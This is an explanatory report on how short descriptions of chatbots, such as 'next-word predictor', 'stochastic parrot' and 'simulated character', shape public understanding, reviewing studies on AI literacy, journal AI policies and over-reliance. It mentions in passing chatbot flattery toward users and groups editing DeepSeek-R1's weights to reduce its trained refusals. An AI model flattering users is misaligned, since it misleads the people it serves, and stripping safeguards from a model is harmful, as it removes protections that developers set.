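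Both experiments measured what people thought and did immediately after watching one video. In ordinary life, people may hear dozens of times that chatbots predict the next word, from teachers, journalists and friends with different opinions of AI. They may also hear in an advertisement the same day that a chatbot understands them. Repeating the next-word explanation could strengthen its effect or make people stop noticing it, and we can't tell which from a single viewing.

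### Knowledge and magic

Weizenbaum's idea about magic reappears in a series of marketing studies. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) examines whether people who know more about AI are more willing to use it. In four polls, between 64% and 74% of respondents expected that they would be, and all 36 executives surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at more knowledgeable customers.

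The researchers found the opposite in seven studies. In one, 1,006 Americans took a 25-question quiz about AI, then said whether they would prefer a human or an AI to do five tasks, such as creating a recipe or coming up with a funny story. On a seven-point scale, each additional correct answer moved people's preference 0.10 points towards the human, so ten more correct answers would move it by about one point.

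People who scored lower also agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems magical" and "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry". Tully and colleagues argue that these people are more likely to think an AI needs a sense of humour to write a funny story, so the result seems magical and awes them. People who know more about AI can see how a program might do this by matching patterns, and are less impressed.

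By their own figures, magic seems to be only part of the reason. In the study of 1,006 Americans, it accounted for 0.01 to 0.03 points of the 0.10-point difference per question, or at most about a third. In another study of 1,000 people, magic and awe together accounted for a larger share of a smaller difference (0.04 points per question).

The pattern also depends on the task. In the last study, 1,006 people each considered ten tasks. Half of them got tasks that seem to require human qualities, such as writing an opinionated editorial for a news outlet. The other half got tasks in the same fields that don't seem to require those qualities, such as checking facts and sources. People with lower quiz scores were more willing than people with higher scores to give an AI the first kind of task, but less willing to give it the second. Knowing more about AI may make people more selective about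 what they use it for, rather than less willing to use it in general.

The relationship between knowledge and actual use is less clear. In a study of 401 people, Tully and colleagues found that those with lower quiz scores reported using AI products more often over the previous six months. But neither the seven-country survey by Greussing and colleagues nor the Rutgers survey found that users know less about AI than other people. These studies asked different questions of different kinds of participants. The 401 people came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for money, and answered questions about image generators, sleep apps and website design services as well as chatbots.

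Careless answers may also explain some of the pattern. Someone who clicks at random will do badly on a quiz and report more use of unusual products than most people. Most of the studies used attention checks to guard against this. In a study of 234 students, 42% failed the check, but the result was similar when they were excluded.

Tully and colleagues measured what people knew but didn't teach them anything, so their studies can't show that explaining AI makes people less interested in it. They warn that "efforts to demystify AI may inadvertently reduce its appeal", but also say this needs testing. Chen and colleagues' first experiment did include an explanation, and people who watched the machine video felt more positive about language models than people who saw no video. This result doesn't support the warning, though the video lasted only five minutes and liking a technology isn't the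 same as wanting to use it.

The quizzes also covered much more than the mechanism. The 25-question quiz included questions on where companies use AI, how to use it well and what the law requires. A high or low score therefore doesn't establish whether someone knows that a chatbot predicts the next word or believes that it looks up its answers.

Among the 1,000 people in the study of magic and awe, those who scored higher on knowledge of AI thought it was more capable of tasks such as composing a song or driving a car. People can therefore find AI less magical and still have a higher opinion of what it can do. This corrects Weizenbaum's picture, in which people stop considering a program intelligent once they understand it.

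Participants in the same study rated how much they feared that AI would turn against humans, make them obsolete, take away their humanity or make them lose the ability to connect with each other. Those with lower quiz scores were more afraid, by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale for each wrong answer, but they were also more interested in using AI.

This is indirect evidence about whether explaining the mechanism reduces worry about AI's risks. Learning about AI might calm people, or people who are less afraid might be more willing to read about it. The average also combines the fear that AI will turn against humans with worries about loneliness, which people may have for different reasons. Because the quiz tested general knowledge of AI, the result doesn't show whether people who believe chatbots only predict the next word worry less than people who think chatbots reason.

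## Describing a language model briefly without misleading

Most people will only ever hear a sentence or two about how chatbots work. No description that short can cover pretraining, post-training, tools and memory, so incompleteness is a weak objection to "it predicts the next word". A more useful test is what people can work out from the description. Someone with a legal question, for example, needs to know whether a chatbot might make up a law and whether it will remember the conversation.

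### Lin's distinctions and misconceptions

Lin thinks people go wrong about language models mainly by confusing things they should keep apart:

- Pretraining and the deployed system. A model can do much more once developers connect it to other software. GeneGPT, which gives a model access to public biology databases, scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.
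- The learned distribution and a single sample. A reply is one of many that the model could have produced, so one dull poem doesn't show that it can only write dull poems.
- The three kinds of memory: the weights, the current conversation and outside stores. A product can keep something in one and not in the others.
- Competence and agency. A system can be good at a task without having beliefs or intentions of its own.

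Lin uses these distinctions to diagnose six misconceptions, each of which is partly true.

| Misconception | What is true | What people miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It is just autocomplete, or a stochastic parrot | Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token | Post-training and tools change what the system can do |
| It gives the average of the internet | Pretraining fits the common patterns in a vast body of text | Bland writing usually comes from prompts, settings and later training |
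| It only repeats its training data | Models sometimes reproduce passages word for word | Most output recombines patterns from many sources |
| It remembers everything about me, or nothing | Chatting doesn't change the weights, but a product may store information elsewhere | The answer depends on the kind of memory |
| Post-training is a removable filter on a neutral model | Some products do have separate filters | Post-training changes the weights, and the pretraining data wasn't neutral either |
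| It thinks like a human, or understands nothing | Models do many tasks well without a human-like mind | Doing a task well and being an agent are different things |

The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 shows why people believe a model's refusals come from a filter that can be removed. In DeepSeek's official app, R1 refuses many political questions or gives the party line. Some of this comes from filters on the company's servers, which can interrupt or overwrite a reply, and some from the model's training. Anyone who runs the downloaded weights avoids the filters but not the trained refusals. Independent groups have reduced those too, but they had to change the weights.

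### How a slogan becomes a rule

Lin also looks for these misconceptions in the AI policies of academic publishers and psychology associations. The publisher SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science both state that language models "are unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". The slogan that models understand nothing is now part of the reasoning behind these rules for researchers.

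The rules may be sensible, but this is a poor reason for them. Lin describes AlphaEvolve, a search system guided by a language model, which worked on 67 mathematics problems. It found the best-known solution to most of them and improved on several. People can disagree about whether that is creative thinking, but a journal editor doesn't need to decide. Lin suggests asking which tasks are at issue and how reliably a particular system does them. Requiring authors to check every claim against the original source would make sense however creative the models became.

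Confusion about memory can also lead to bad rules. The American Psychological Association warns that the organisation running an AI system "will likely have access to" whatever people enter. This is good advice for a reviewer about to paste a confidential manuscript into a public chatbot, but it doesn't apply to a model on the reviewer's own computer, like the one Piper installed on a laptop. The manuscript could enter a model's weights only if the company kept the conversation and later trained a model on it, but a reviewer might conclude that the chatbot learned the manuscript as soon as it was pasted in and could repeat it to strangers. Lin would base the policy on where a product stores information, who can read it, and whether the company may use it for training.

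Lin is less convincing about an APS warning that models can write things that are "linguistically but not scientifically plausible". Models do write such things, and APS claims only that they can. Lin reads the warning as a version of the autocomplete slogan, implying that a system trained on language couldn't produce sound science.

Better wording in these policies might not change what researchers do. Lin cites an analysis in which roughly 70% of journals had adopted AI policies, mostly requiring authors to disclose their use of AI. Authors rarely disclosed it, and AI-assisted writing was about as common in journals with a policy as in those without one.

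### Where Lin's own terms are open to dispute

Lin writes that language models are next-token predictors "at the mechanistic level", but next-token prediction describes how they produce output, not the mechanism they learn. Othello-GPT, for example, learned to represent the board without tools or post-training. Lin's reply to "just autocomplete" is mostly about what developers add to a pretrained model. Lin writes of a model connected to tools, "The predictor is unchanged; the system is not", which could lead a reader to conclude wrongly that the model without its tools is just autocomplete.

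Lin also calls language models "simulators of discourse and task performance". "Simulator" suits conversation better than tasks, because it suggests that the task isn't really performed, just as a simulated storm isn't a real storm. But a simulated addition that gives the right answer is a real addition.

Lin states that models lack human-like understanding, then concludes that the four distinctions don't settle whether models "genuinely understand". These claims are compatible because Lin uses human-like understanding to mean the kind that comes from having a body and experiences. But Lin also states as fact that models aren't conscious, which the four distinctions don't establish.

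### Five descriptions and five questions

The next table compares the answers a reader would probably draw from five short descriptions. "It simulates characters" means that a model continues a text as a certain kind of speaker would, such as a helpful assistant. The answers are this report's own inferences from the evidence in the earlier sections, not a finding by Lin or anyone else, and a survey of readers might give different results.

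| Description | Can it invent facts? | Can it solve a problem not in its data? | Will it answer the same way twice? | Does it remember me? | Can I infer one skill from another? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Best answer** | Yes | Often | Not always | Depends on the product | Only with caution |
| It looks up answers | No (wrong) | No (wrong) | Yes (wrong) | Unclear | No (nearly right) |
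| It is advanced autocomplete | Yes (right) | No (wrong) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| It is a stochastic parrot | Yes (right) | No (wrong) | Not always (right) | Unclear | Unclear |
| It simulates characters | Yes (right) | Perhaps (partly right) | Not always (right) | Unclear | Yes (wrong) |
| Developers trained it first to predict text and then to do tasks well | Perhaps (partly right) | Yes (right) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

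"It looks up answers" is the most misleading of the five descriptions, and it was also the most popular choice in the Searchlight survey. It would lead people to one nearly correct conclusion, but for a bad reason. They wouldn't take a single correct answer as much evidence that other answers will be correct, because a database can contain one fact and lack another.

Calling a chatbot "autocomplete" or a "parrot" usefully prepares people for invented facts. But both terms also suggest that it can't do anything new, and someone who believes that may never try it on a hard problem. Only readers who know what "stochastic" means will learn from "stochastic parrot" that a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time.

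People who think of a chatbot as a simulated character should expect it to improvise, and so to make things up and vary its answers. But they may also expect the character to have all the skills a real person like it would have, and a model that writes like a mathematician may be unable to count the mugs in a picture.

The description based on both stages of training is the only one that doesn't lead to a wrong answer, but it leaves a lot unclear. Someone with room for four sentences could write:

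"A chatbot is a program that developers trained first to predict text and then to do tasks well. It can solve problems it has never seen, but it can also make things up, and it may give a different answer if you ask again. It may fail at a task that looks easier than one it has just done. Whether it remembers you depends on the product and its settings."

Only the opening sentence describes how chatbots work. Few readers could infer the rest from it, so stating it directly is safer.

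### Human-like words and deflationary ones

In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) write that AI can't make up facts or make mistakes, because these words imply that it has a mind. They also object to words for communication, such as "told" and "lied", and to sentences like "ChatGPT helps the students", in which the system is the one that acts.

They argue that such language leads people to trust AI too much and hides the responsibility of those who build and use it. Lin mentions *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian case that shows how this could matter in court. A tribunal held the airline liable for misinformation from its chatbot and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could be separately responsible. A person used to hearing that "the chatbot lied" might find that suggestion more reasonable than it is. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create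 gaps in accountability* (2026) also recommends that policy use more "operational" language, which describes what a system does and who runs it.

It is hard to avoid describing language models in human-like terms. Ibrahim and Cheng (2026) analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that such terms are becoming more common in work on language models. They describe the tendency as automatic, even among technical experts.

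Bender and Inie advise writers to name the person using a system and what they use it for, and to call a system "good for" something instead of "good at" it. The distinction is useful because a system can do well at a task without helping its users much, as two medical trials that Lin describes show. In 2024, GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources. Yet doctors who could use GPT-4 scored only 2 points higher than those who couldn't, a difference that may have been due to chance.

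A later trial used the same cases but had the doctor and the AI assess each one separately before the AI combined their views. Doctors working this way were 82–85% accurate, compared with 75% for those using conventional resources. So a writer who reported only how useful GPT-4 was in 2024 would have missed how much it could already do.

Deflationary descriptions can hide what models are able to do. In The Argument, Piper calls the next-word account "highbrow misinformation", a term the philosopher Joseph Heath coined for claims about climate change that are rarely technically false but still mislead educated readers. Piper argues that people who believe chatbots merely guess words will underrate a useful product and could also dismiss warnings that AI might act against human interests. Lin, who also criticises human-like language, agrees that calling models parrots understates some of their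 risks, including misuse.

Piper suggests instead describing chatbots as machines for interpreting text and finding the response "that will get the highest approval from their creators". This covers post-training on human preferences and helps explain flattery, but it fits less well with training on checkable tasks, which doesn't depend on anyone's approval. Bender and Inie would also want Piper to justify words like "interpreting".

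In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about researchers who named part of a program "UNDERSTAND". He suggested calling it "G0034" instead, then seeing whether they could convince anyone that it did "some part of understanding". This is good advice, and it applies equally to dismissive names. A researcher who names a program "PARROT" has also assumed the answer. Under McDermott's rule, the evidence may still justify the human-like word.

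"G0034" isn't much use to ordinary readers, though. They need to know that a chatbot sometimes says false things, and "makes things up" conveys this quickly. A writer who dislikes the phrase can use "produces false statements" with little loss of meaning. There is also little evidence that a human-like description does much harm by itself. For example, the video that presented models as companions didn't measurably change how often people accepted a model's answers.

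### Testing whether a description helps

A good description should help people decide when to rely on a chatbot. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a text built around the next-word account. The text explains that a word like "furry" is more likely than "bottle" to follow "The dog is", and that ChatGPT doesn't think as humans do and is "simply an extremely large statistical model". It also describes ChatGPT's limitations, including that it may explain quantum physics well but fail a simple logic problem, and gives tips on using it.

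The researchers randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read either the whole text or only a general introduction to ChatGPT. Each student then saw eight mathematics puzzles with answers ChatGPT had actually given, half of them wrong, and decided whether to accept each answer.

| | Whole text | Introduction only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 48.7% | 55.9% |
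| Rejected a right answer | 36.8% | 19.1% |

The difference in accepting wrong answers could easily be due to chance, but the difference in rejecting right ones was statistically significant. Overall, students who read the whole text made the right decision about 57% of the time, compared with about 63% for the others. They also felt they had learned more about how ChatGPT works.

The text may have made students more doubtful in general. Puppart and Aru think this explanation fits poorly, because general doubt should also have reduced the students' acceptance of wrong answers. That acceptance did fall by seven points, however, and the experiment had too few students to rule out a real effect of that size. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the next-word account from that of the warnings and tips that came with it.

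Teaching people where a model fails seems more promising than teaching them how it works. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025), 20 people said whether they would use GPT-3.5 for each of 20 exam questions. They then studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and decided again for the same questions. Eighteen got better at predicting when the model would fail, and the average improvement was large.

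The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions twice. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, because most of the people the researchers first tried to recruit online misunderstood the task or didn't take it seriously. After the lessons, accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios, apparently because people applied a description to questions it didn't fit.

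An earlier study found that the same lessons didn't help people answer more questions correctly when working with a model. Stringham and colleagues point out that answering questions with a model is a different skill, since it also depends on whether people can answer the questions themselves.

Lists of weaknesses also go out of date. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 got five kinds of problem wrong at least a third of the time, while GPT-4o got only one kind wrong that often. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests giving the public simple reports of how a model is likely to behave, since a score of 85% on a benchmark means little to most people. Someone would have to rewrite these reports for each new model.

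Practice may have a longer-lasting effect than a list. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, studied a two-hour workshop for French pupils aged 13 to 15. The pupils learned how language models generate text and why they make errors. They also practised predicting whether a prompt would get a good answer, testing it and revising it. Two days later, they and pupils who hadn't attended used a chatbot to solve six science problems. The researchers suggested a prompt for each problem, but half the prompts left out important information.

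Pupils who attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% for the others. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and their final answers were slightly better. But the researchers assigned whole classes, not individual pupils, and left out 27 who attended the workshop but missed the test. It is also unclear whether the explanation of the mechanism contributed anything beyond the practice.

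Training users can't correct every error, because some errors begin with the users themselves. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) taught people about AI and how to write prompts. Afterwards, the chatbot was less likely to repeat their incorrect rankings, but their mistakes still affected its advice.

None of these studies compares one short description with another, but the method Hong and Roth (2026) used in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* could be used to do so. They showed people a yes-or-no question and a model's answer, then asked them to predict its answer to a related question. For example, the first question might be whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the second whether it could outrun a sports car. People predicted better when they could also read the model's explanation of its first answer, even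 though such explanations may not describe how the model reached that answer.

Researchers could randomly assign people to read one of the five descriptions in the table, or none, and then have them predict a chatbot's answers to a mixture of questions it gets right and wrong. The mixture matters because a description that only made people more doubtful would help them predict the wrong answers but make them worse at predicting the right ones. Researchers should also check for general optimism as well as accuracy. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), people predicted how empathetic a chatbot would be from the instructions they had written for it, and their predictions correlated well (0.68) with a measure taken inside the model. But people still overestimated the chatbot's good traits and underestimated its bad ones.
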